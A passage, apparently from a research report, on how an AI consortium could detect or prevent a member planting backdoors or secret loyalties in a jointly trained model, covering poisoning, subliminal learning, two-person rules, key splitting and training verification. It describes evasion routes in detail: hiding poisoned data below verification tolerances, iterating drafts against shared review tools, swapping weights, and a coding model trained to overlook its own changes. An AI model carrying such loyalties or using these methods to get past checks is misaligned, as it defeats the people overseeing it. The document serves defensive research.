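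Later experiments suggest that lesson is too general. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) found that further training on harmless data removed backdoors, even though the data did not target the trigger. The paper offers two possible reasons for the difference. Its backdoor was unlike anything in the later training data, whereas the one in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the safety data. It also set a stricter standard for a surviving backdoor than *Sleeper Agents*, which looked only for a short hostile phrase or for code with a vulnerability.

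Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a more deliberate cleanup method for a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender trains a second, known backdoor into the model and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one as well. In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-weight agent, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors, and the second step removed almost all of the rest.

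The method worked less well when the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, because the first step then erased only about 36 per cent of them. Even after a successful cleaning, Huang and colleagues could still detect an internal response to the old trigger. They tested one small model with narrow backdoors, so it is unclear how far the results would apply to a large model with a broad loyalty. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining survived clean post-training, and concluded that developers cannot assume post-training will remove earlier poison.

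Honest later training is thus worth having, but the members should not count it as a second key. Nobody can predict whether it will remove a particular backdoor, so h(p) stays at 1 for a supplier whose poison gets past the filter.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that poisoning split across stages can succeed even when each part looks harmless by itself. Two honest members could therefore each test one stage correctly and still miss the attack. Someone also has to test the finished model and examine each member's contributions to all the stages together.

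### Data written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Such text can pass on traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The lists did not mention owls, so a member who filtered them would have found nothing to remove.

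Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when both models came from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne therefore advise developers to be especially careful with data generated by the model they are training. More recent work suggests that this is still the main danger, but that data from other models is not entirely safe. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design, though it was usually much weaker than between identical models. Among students in one model family that clearly picked up the teacher's preference for an animal, the probability of naming that animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. The median rise was 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had seen their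 training data in a different order.

The effect also extends beyond simple tastes. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a student on number lists from a teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student answered in French on only 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never for men's names. Teacher and student again shared a base model. Dubiński and colleagues worry that secret loyalties could spread in the same way, but they tested only simpler behaviours.

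Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes earlier studies that identified the affected part of an otherwise clean dataset. It also describes a method that could suit a consortium because it requires several datasets for the same task. If only a minority of the datasets carry the trait, the method keeps the trait out of the model's answers, but a model trained on an affected dataset still learns it.

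Since reading the data is not enough, the provenance record has to show which model generated each synthetic example, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. The members can then refuse data from a model that only its supplier has examined. They could also have one member write the prompts and another run a generator that they have all agreed on. This would stop a supplier from passing on a trait by secretly training the generator first, though the members would still have to trust the generator they chose.

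### What the division costs

Separating duties slows work down. A researcher who could have changed the filter, restarted the training and looked at the result in an afternoon has to wait for two other organisations. Banerjee and Aarne warn that dividing up the work on data filters lowers productivity and may produce worse filters, which would weaken the check that the division was meant to protect. They expect developers to avoid many such measures unless researchers find ways to make them less burdensome.

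The strictest rules could make some forms of cooperation impossible. Thiergart and colleagues want to keep each group of systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a single building and limit how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers would go on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might rule out training spread across several sites, or reduce it to something like exchanging updates once a day by courier. States that each wanted to keep their own machines at home would have to accept weaker protection or give up that arrangement. Because the draft is meant to prevent theft as well as tampering, a project that publishes its weights would not need all of the draft's measures.

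Dividing the work also leaves fewer people who understand the whole pipeline. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this concentrates power in those few. Division also makes problems harder to find. An evaluator who has never seen the training data has less idea of what to test for, and after an incident there may be nobody who can trace a strange behaviour back through four organisations.

The members can partly avoid this drawback by limiting who can change things more strictly than who can read them. For example, B alone might edit the training code while all five members can inspect it. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured such openness because many reviewers can examine a design that does not depend on secrecy. But Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filtering methods confidential, since an attacker who knows how a filter works can write data to get around it.

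Both are probably right about their own case. A good lock stays safe when everyone knows how it works, because the attacker still lacks the key. Existing data filters are not good enough to stay safe once their workings are known, and Thiergart and colleagues consider reliable detection of malicious data an unsolved research problem. C could reasonably show the filter to E, who has to test it, and hide the details from B, who supplies the data. B would then have to accept that C sometimes rejects its documents without a full explanation.

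A consortium can also limit the delays by applying strict controls only where they matter most. Thiergart and colleagues reserve their tightest controls for systems that touch the protected weights, and let AI models run research experiments in a less restricted part of the network. Similarly, one member could work alone to test a new filter on a small model that the consortium will delete afterwards. The division of roles would apply once the filter was going to be used on data for the joint model.

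## When does requiring a second approval stop an insider?

Separation of duties gives different jobs to different members, while a two-person rule requires a second person to approve actions within a single job. For example, whoever operates the machines may not start a training run until somebody else has approved it. The second approval stops an insider only if the approver would recognise a harmful action and the insider cannot get around the approver. Both conditions are fairly easy to meet for a few well-defined steps, such as unlocking or releasing the weights. They are much harder to meet for changes to data, rewards and code, where a defecting member would probably plant an objective.

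### The second person in nuclear weapons work

The US armed forces apply the rule to the nuclear weapons in their custody. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations*, an older order, also requires both people to have technical knowledge of the task and be positioned to notice a wrong step. A guard who watches a technician without understanding the work therefore doesn't count as the second person.

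A U.S. Air Force instruction of March 2020 sets out the requirements for two-person teams. A commander authorises each member, who must be certified under a personnel reliability programme, know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and be assigned to that particular task. Members also take a closed-book test of at least 20 questions, with a pass mark of 80 per cent, and repeat the training every 15 months.

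Areas where the rule applies are called no-lone zones. A violation occurs as soon as one person alone has had a chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nobody touched anything. Each team member must also step in immediately to stop a wrong act, so the work continues only while both people agree to it.

Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and neither may a guard at the entrance and someone inside. People with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets about ways to set off a weapon without authorization, may not belong to any team that could reach a weapon. The nearest equivalent in a consortium is a member who knows exactly what the filters and tests miss, and that member should not be one of the two who approve new data.

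The two-person rule can also work between countries. At allied bases, foreign nationals may join a two-person team if their government runs an equivalent reliability programme, so each side relies partly on the other's vetting.

At missile launch control sites, the Air Force allows one qualified person to watch a certain door alone if the crew has first removed all the critical components. Two padlocks secure the entrance. In one version, the person at the door knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also fixes a numbered seal to the door and checks the number with somebody off site when attaching the seal and again when breaking it. Nobody may keep spare seals at the site. Even if people with both combinations opened the door together, they would leave evidence that a third person could check.

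The U.S. Air Force now claims less for its two-person rule than it once did. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the rule as ensuring that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. In the 2020 instruction, the aim is to "minimize and detect" opportunities for such an act.

A second person can check a nuclear crew member's actions more easily than an AI researcher's, because nuclear crews follow explicit written directions that each action can be compared with. A researcher who changes the mixture of training data is usually trying something that nobody has written down, so the second person has to judge whether the change is a good idea. A harmful change may look like a reasonable experiment.

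### Code review and the SLSA levels

Software developers have their own version of the rule in code review, where a colleague reads a proposed change before it enters the shared program. Multi-party authorisation extends the idea from code to actions. For example, a computer might open a protected file only after enough people have approved the request.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for showing how a piece of software was produced. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a track for writing and reviewing source code (SLSA, 2025). The track's specification, *Source*, has four levels. Developers reach level 1 by using a version control system, which stores each version of the code separately, and level 2 by keeping a tamper-resistant history of who changed what. At level 3, the system automatically enforces the organisation's own rules. At level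 4, two trusted people must agree to every change before it enters a protected version of the code.

Two people have to approve the final version of a change, so its author cannot get approval for a harmless draft and then add to it. An approval for one project does not carry over to another. If the organisation switches a control off, it can claim the protection again only for changes made after switching it back on.

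The standard would still leave gaps in a consortium. The author of a change can be one of the two trusted persons, so if the author is the defector, only one honest person checks it. The two trusted persons can also work for the same company. A consortium would do better to require two reviewers in addition to the author, with all three from different members.

Reviewers also have to be able to read what they approve. SLSA requires the system to clearly display every change to plain text, but only recommends this for other files. Jia Tan hid the XZ Utils backdoor in files that were not plain text, and a model's weights are not plain text either. A reviewer could not detect a secret loyalty by looking at the changed weights, however they were displayed.

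### Theft and tampering need different rules

The best-known two-party rule at an AI company, Anthropic's, is mainly a defence against theft. Under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic had announced the plan in October 2024 as a way to remove standing access to the weights and reduce the risk of someone copying them.

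A member can alter the model without opening the weights, by poisoning training data or changing a reward. Rules against tampering therefore have to cover everything that influences the weights during training. There are many more such influences than places where someone could copy the weights.

Anthropic also requires additional reviews for some changes in the code repositories that hold weights and security systems. It names a team responsible for each critical part of these repositories and makes authors sign their changes cryptographically. It expects outside partners that host its models to have multi-party code review and approval controls, which shows that one company can impose such rules on another by contract.

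But Anthropic does not claim that the ASL-3 standard stops a sophisticated insider, which it defines as one who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-party rule applies to these same people. It may well deter them, and it makes one stolen account less useful, but a consortium member at level 4 would be outside the standard's scope. Anthropic widened this exclusion when it updated its policy on 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

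Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the ASL-3 protections or stronger ones. The company also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and for training data that conflicts with its published description of how its models should behave. This monitoring is closer to what a consortium needs, but it finds problems after they occur, whereas a second approval is required before an action goes ahead.

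Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can automate most AI research. Developers should then make a strong case that even a malicious insider with the greatest possible access would get little help in causing a catastrophe, including by modifying a model without permission. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The research organisation RAND also focused on theft in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access to them. Banerjee and Aarne classify the report as work on secrecy and point out that nobody has produced an equivalent framework for protecting models from tampering. That gap matters most to projects that plan to publish their weights anyway, such as NVIDIA's coalition.

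What a second approver would have to notice depends on the defector's access level:

| Defector's access level | Action that needs a second approval | What the approver has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, supplies data | Adding a dataset | A few hundred poisoned documents among millions |
| 2, computes updates | Accepting an update | A hidden behaviour in a list of numbers |
| 3, runs one stage | Changing a filter, reward or test | A score that slightly favours one actor |
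| 4, operates the machines or holds the weights | Starting a training job or releasing a model | Code or weights that differ from the approved version |
| 5, has an accomplice | Any of these | That the other approver is dishonest |

Only the level 4 row resembles the nuclear case, because there the approver can compare a hash with the one on record. In the first three rows, the approver needs tools to find a planted behaviour, and existing tools are unreliable.

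### Splitting a key among the members

A consortium can enforce an approval rule mathematically, without relying on an administrator's goodwill. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret number among n parties so that any t of them can recover it and fewer than t learn nothing about it. The secret can be the key that decrypts the model's weights.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The person who splits it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. Each member receives one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses x = 0 at 7. A line through a single point can cross x = 0 at any height, so to a member with only one point, the secret could be anything.

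For a higher threshold, the line becomes a curve,

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. It takes t points to fix such a curve, and with t − 1 points every value of s remains possible. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every value exactly equally likely.)

With a threshold of t out of n members, up to t − 1 can collude without learning anything, and up to n − t can refuse to take part without blocking the rest. If the threshold is 6 of 9, five colluders learn nothing, and the project can continue if three members refuse. Six of nine is also the two-thirds share that the "Intelsat for AGI" proposal would require for control of the weights.

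| Threshold for nine members | Colluders who learn nothing | Refusals the project survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 of 9 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 7 | 1 |

The two numbers always add up to eight, so increasing protection against collusion also makes the project easier to block. The distribution of shares matters too. If a leading member held four of the nine shares and the others held one each, it would need only two accomplices to reach six. It could also block the project by itself, because the other members would have only five shares between them.

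The main limitation is that computers have to decrypt the weights to use them. Once six members have unlocked a model for training, its weights are in memory, where whoever operates the machines may be able to copy or change them. The person who splits the key also knows the whole key, unless the members generate it jointly.

With a threshold signature, members never assemble the full key. Each approving member makes a partial signature on the hash of the finished model, and six partial signatures combine into one that anyone can check. A lone operator cannot swap the weights after the last test if the machines that run the model reject anything unsigned and the operator cannot switch that check off. If the signature also covered the system prompt, it could have blocked the change to Grok's instructions. But the signature only proves that six members approved this exact file, and six honest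 members could still sign a model with a secret loyalty that none of them had found.

### Reviewers who miss the same things

Two reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches a bad change with probability 0.6 and so misses it with probability 0.4. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the time. If both rely on the same tool and simply accept its verdict, they miss it together 40 per cent of the time, and the second reviewer has added nothing. Between these extremes, the chance that both miss it is

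q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

where q is each reviewer's chance of missing the change and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. With q at 0.4 and ρ at 0.5, the result is 28 per cent.

The 16 per cent figure also depends on both reviewers being honest. If the author is a defector and counts as one of the two trusted persons, the figure is 40 per cent even without a shared tool.

A large panel can approve a bad change even when some of its reviewers notice the problem. Suppose a change needs approval from six of nine members, and its author is the only dishonest one. The change passes if at least five of the other eight miss the problem. With independent reviewers this happens about 17 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if there were two independent reviewers who both had to approve. If a single objection were enough to stop the change, all eight would have to miss the problem,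 which would happen about once in 1,500 times. A simple vote lets the majority overrule the one person who noticed something, much as NIST overruled the warnings about Dual_EC.

If every member had a permanent veto, any one of them could halt the project. A reasonable compromise is to let an objection pause a change until its author has explained how they made it and an outsider the members agree on has looked at it.

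All these figures apply only to a passive defector. A defector who has the reviewers' tool can test drafts until one passes, then submit that one. If each draft has a 40 per cent chance of passing, this takes two or three attempts on average, and everyone who relies on the tool will then miss the problem. An average detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool works against an insider.

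The problem has become more serious now that AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, the creator of the programming tool Claude Code, who reported that AI had written all of the code he contributed in December 2025. Their scenario of a backdoored coding model is set in a future where a handful of agents write nearly all new code, so poisoning one puts flaws into software across the economy.

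A consortium could create the same weakness by using one model to both write and review code. Suppose member B supplies a coding model that all five members use. An engineer at B asks it to write a change to the training program, and reviewers at D and E ask the same model whether the change is safe. The record shows approvals from two independent members. But if B has trained the model to overlook code that the model itself added, neither approval is evidence that the change is safe. Even if B is honest, a flaw that the model fails to recognize can get past the engineer and both reviewers.

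SLSA's definitions partly cover this case, because a trusted person has to be human. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot" from review only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code, and a model that B trained by itself would fail that condition. But an engineer who passes on the model's verdict without reading the code would still count as a trusted person, because the standard cannot show how somebody reached a decision.

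AI review is still useful. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that extra checks do not slow its engineers too much. A model that reads every line may catch more than a tired human who reads a few. But the company warns in its 2026 policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

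Members could make reviewers' mistakes less correlated by using review models from different suppliers, and by having people read the most important changes without AI help. Different models may still share blind spots, so it would be worth measuring the overlap by slipping 100 known bad changes into the review queue and recording which ones each reviewer misses. If two reviewers each missed 40 and only about 16 of these were the same, their mistakes would be roughly independent. If 35 were the same, the second reviewer would have caught only 5 of the 40 changes that the first missed. The test covers only the kinds of bad change that somebody thought to include.

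### Habit, favours and executives

Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless requests may start approving them without reading. If each reviewer reads only half of the requests carefully, each reviewer's chance of catching a bad change falls from 60 to 30 per cent, and two such reviewers both miss it 49 per cent of the time. If both are careless on the same days, for instance just before a deadline, that figure rises to 58 per cent. Requiring two approvals for every trivial edit may therefore make a consortium's review of important changes less effective.

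Members can also trade approvals without any secret plan. For example, C might approve B's new training code because B approved C's reward last week and both want to meet the schedule. This gives B some of the advantages of level 5 even though C is not an accomplice, and both may feel they have done nothing wrong.

Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder for an author to rely on a friendly member for approval. In a consortium of nine, an author with one friendly member among the other eight can always get that member's approval if authors choose their own reviewers. With one randomly chosen reviewer, the chance is one in eight. If two reviewers from different members must both approve, one friend is not enough, and an author with three friends would draw two of them only about 11 per cent of the time. The same reviewers must handle any resubmission, or the author could withdraw the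 request and resubmit it until the draw produced friendly reviewers.

Executives are harder to constrain because they can often change the rule. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders may have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, identifies the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk for secret loyalties. It describes a chief executive who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems and orders those systems to make the next generation loyal to the executive, without any other human knowing. Requiring approval from two AI agents would not help in that case, because both would obey the same person.

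*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends security that holds even against senior executives, though it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. A consortium has an advantage over a single company because no member's chief executive can dismiss another member's reviewers. It keeps this advantage only if the approvals must come from different members, not just different people, since two engineers at D have the same employer and can receive the same instruction.

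The rule also has to bind the administrators of the system that enforces it. xAI required review of changes to Grok's prompt, and somebody bypassed the review. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its own controls. SLSA lets administrators change a project's security settings, and it only recommends that a second person agree before they delete part of the code's history. In a consortium, such changes should need approval from as many members as releasing the model does. Otherwise, a defector with an administrator's account could lower the number of required approvals to one, approve its own change and then restore the original number.

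## How can members verify that the model was trained as agreed?

A second approver can check that the file to be released matches the hash on record, but this does not show how the weights were trained. Suppose member D runs the machines for a consortium of five. D could add a dataset of its own, leave out another member's, or keep training after the others stop watching, and the resulting file would look like any other file of weights.

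Verifying the training lets the other four members confirm that the declared data, code and settings produced the final weights. They formed a consortium because none of them could afford a whole run alone, so they check the training by repeating small parts of it and using records to link those parts. This mainly defends against a member at level 4. It works only if the defector cannot rewrite the records, cannot predict which parts the others will repeat, and does not control the tools they use.

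### Checking a run without repeating all of it

Before training starts, D publishes hashes of the dataset, the code, the settings and the starting weights. This commits D to them, because a file changed later would no longer match its hash. For a large dataset, D can use a Merkle tree. A program hashes every document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that one document belongs to a dataset of a billion documents, D needs to supply only about 30 other hashes.

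During training, D adds to this provenance record by saving copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and listing the examples used between them. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record with the weights, gradients, random seeds and data for every step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. One copy of a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 500,000 steps would take 405 petabytes. D therefore saves checkpoints only occasionally and publishes the hash of each.

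Another member, acting as verifier, can pick a segment of training between two checkpoints. It loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed examples and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

Repeating the training rarely gives exactly the same result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The processors in a GPU add numbers in whatever order they finish, and the differences build up. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the whole training of a small image model with the same starting weights and data order. The copy ended up 96 per cent as far from the original as an independently trained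 model would. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1 per cent.

Verifiers therefore re-run short segments and allow a tolerance. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measure the error of a segment as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the checkpoint at the start, w′ is the checkpoint at the end, and ŵ is the verifier's own result. If D skipped the segment and saved the starting weights again, w′ equals w and e is 1. For an honest segment, e should be close to zero.

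The tolerance can be loose enough to let incomplete training pass. Nguyen and colleagues set it at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest runs, and for one type of image model it ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, the trainer had computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

The verifier must choose the segments to check at random after D has committed to the whole run. If D learns the choices as training proceeds, it can cheat after the last chosen segment without being caught. Each segment of the run must also start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released model. Otherwise D could submit an honest run for checking and release a different model.

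### How many segments to repeat

If D altered a of N segments and the verifier re-runs r of them, the chance of missing every altered segment is roughly

(1 − r/N)ᵃ

With 1,000 segments, the chances of catching D at least once are:

| Segments re-run | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 500 | 50% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

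Re-running a random sample of training segments is good at catching a member who skipped much of the training to save money, but much worse at catching one who changed a single segment to plant a backdoor. If training is divided into 1,000 segments, the verifier would need to re-run 950 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of catching that change. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the chance of drawing a particular segment was between 1.5 and 12 per cent.

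D could also spread a few hundred poisoned documents over many segments. The verifier would then almost certainly re-run some of those segments, but might not detect the poisoning. If a run of 260 billion tokens is split into 1,000 segments, each has 260 million tokens, and one extra document of 1,680 tokens is only about 1/155,000 of a segment. If the document changes the weights by less than the tolerance, the segment passes.

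### Proof-of-learning and its critics

Jia and colleagues invented proof-of-learning for other purposes, to settle who had trained a disputed model and to check the work of hired machines. They tested it on two image models and found that the checkpoints developers normally save could be enough. To save effort, their verifier re-ran only the parts of each pass through the data that changed the weights most, because they expected that a forger would have to make large jumps. They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

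This turned out to be wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed how to forge records with little computation. A forger could exploit the tolerance and also steer the verifier towards particular segments, because the rule for choosing them was predictable. Fang and colleagues, who included several of the original inventors, concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

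Proof-of-learning's original goal was also too limited for a consortium. It was meant to stop someone from claiming credit for training without doing the computation. A defecting operator has the consortium's computers and is willing to do all the training, as long as it can add something of its own.

### Proving which data went in

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to treaties between states. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a hashed snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to explain each snapshot with a training record. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could train on hidden machines. Shavit presents this as a design with open problems, and it does not cover small training runs. A member could therefore fine-tune the joint model on a few untracked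 chips without the inspectors noticing, although the final hash would no longer match.

Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter standard, under which a record must withstand even a forger with plenty of computing power. Their main tool uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

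M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

A model's memorisation of a piece of text jumps at the first checkpoint after it trains on that text, then slowly fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in language models with up to a billion weights. If memorisation does not jump where the training record lists the text, the operator probably left the text out. The verifier needs to check only a sample of the text, so the checks can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used for the original training.

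But this test checks for missing data, and a member who plants an objective is more likely to add data. The declared text would still leave its normal traces. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points.

They also require the trainer to fix the starting weights and data order in advance, because a forger who can choose either has more room to invent a plausible record. The five members could each contribute a random number after D has committed to the data, and derive both from all five numbers. (They would first have to publish hashes of their numbers, so that the last to reveal could not pick a convenient one.)

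### Making the results match exactly

If two honest runs gave identical results, the verifier would need no tolerance and could detect even one extra document in any segment it repeated. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way to get identical results. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded borderline values so that the verifier can round them the same way. They obtained exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, using an image model and the small language model GPT-2.

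Exact matches also let members settle disputes with little computation. In Verde, a system that the company Gensyn presented in 2025, several parties run the same training job. If their results differ, a referee compares their hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on until it finds the first step where they differ. Searching a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then finds the first operation in that step on which the parties disagree and repeats only that operation.

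Verde gives the right answer if at least one party is honest, whereas robust aggregation needs an honest majority. But Verde requires at least two parties to each do all the training. That is infeasible for most pretraining runs, though two members might well repeat a fine-tuning stage that used only 1% as many tokens.

Forcing computers to add in a fixed order also slows them down. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Very large models require machines to split individual layers between them, and existing methods reduce communication speed in that part of the work by 64 to 89 per cent.

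### What works today

The best-known check in a real decentralised run covered only part of the training. In 2025 Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers' machines generated the model's attempts at each task, and a method called TOPLOC made a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Checkers could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that a volunteer had used the right model. TOPLOC did not check the changes to the weights, which Prime Intellect computed itself.

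*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that comes closer to what a consortium needs. After every update, the software multiplies the weights by a fixed matrix to get a much smaller set of numbers, then adds a hash of those numbers and a hash of the data to a signed chain. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of updates during training, while the necessary weights are still in memory, which avoids saving huge numbers of checkpoints.

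In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the method added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It caught nearly all attempts to insert, remove or replace data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. It also caught added data that Choi and colleagues' test missed. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run. If the software checks each update with a probability of 1 per cent, D would have a 95 per cent chance of being caught after altering 299 updates, but only a 1 per cent chance after altering one. The 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents could fit into a single update of a large run, though nobody knows whether their effect would survive the rest of training.

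The checking program also runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for academics who want to show that their results are genuine, but a state that operates a consortium's data centre has far more time and skill to unscramble the code.

| Method | Largest scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
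| Jia and colleagues | Two image models | Saved checkpoints, plus re-running the chosen segments |
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights | As little as 1.3% of training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining |
| Peigné and colleagues | Not yet built | An estimated 2 to 10% at 405 billion weights |

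Nguyen and colleagues' method requires so much computation because the verifier also trains its own model to learn what honest training statistics look like. These statistics did not help against forgers who copied real statistics. Re-running ten training segments accounted for almost all of the method's effectiveness and took less than two seconds on the tiny models tested.

The largest model in these tests of complete training runs is less than 3 per cent the size of Covenant-72B, and none of the methods is ready for a frontier model.

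### Trusting the hardware

Some chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, using a secret key that the manufacturer put inside them. This is called attestation. In principle, a member in another country could use it to confirm that D's machines were running the agreed training code, without repeating any of the training.

The members would have to trust the chip manufacturer. In NVIDIA's coalition, the manufacturer is itself a member, so its partners would be relying on the word of a company that might defect. Peigné and colleagues raise a similar objection for treaties between states, since only a handful of firms make suitable chips. They expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

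Another proposal is for the verifier to install a device that records hashes of the traffic between D's machines. D would then have to show that the declared training produces exactly that traffic, which would prevent D from making up a consistent record of calculations that never took place. The device would not record what happens inside each machine, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. NVIDIA's partners contribute mainly to post-training, and EFAI's members plan to share computers in several countries, so both projects would need the design to be extended.

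### A tool that everyone shares

Reproducible builds are a simpler version of the same check. Several people build a program from the same source code and confirm that they get identical files, which could have exposed the XZ Utils backdoor.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how such a check can fail. A compiler turns source code into a working program. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the login program. The compiler also detected when it was compiling its own source code and added both tricks to the new version. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the source. Anyone who inspected the code would find nothing wrong, and everyone who built it with that compiler would get the same backdoored file.

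A consortium has the same weakness if all five members repeat segments with a training library that B supplied. If the library secretly gives extra influence to certain examples, D's run and every re-run will contain the same distortion, so they will match. An AI system that writes both the training code and the verification code could cause the same problem. If it also helps to build its successor, it could pass the flaw on, much as Thompson's compiler did.

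The remedy is to repeat some segments with independent tools. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends repeating the calculations on several different trusted systems. But different tools round differently, so the verifier must again allow a tolerance or use a method like Srivastava and colleagues'. A sensible compromise would be to check most segments with identical tools, which reveals small changes by D, and a few with unrelated tools, which could reveal a large distortion in the shared tools.

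### Swapped weights

A member that holds the final weights may not need to tamper with training. It can make a private copy, fine-tune the copy to be loyal to that member, and deploy it after the tests. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes this as probably the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model if nothing prevents it, and suggests that leading companies do not yet reliably prevent it.

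It is also the easiest attack for a consortium to detect, if the weights are public. Anyone can hash the published file and compare the result with the hashes of the last checkpoint in the provenance record and the file that the evaluators tested.

When a member offers the model as an online service, users see only its answers, so the other members need access to the servers, attested hardware or a check on the answers themselves, such as TOPLOC. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, but these are slow. One system takes up to 15 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model normally needs one pass for every token it writes. The chosen method should also cover the system prompt, which is not part of the weights or their hash.

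### An honest run on poisoned data

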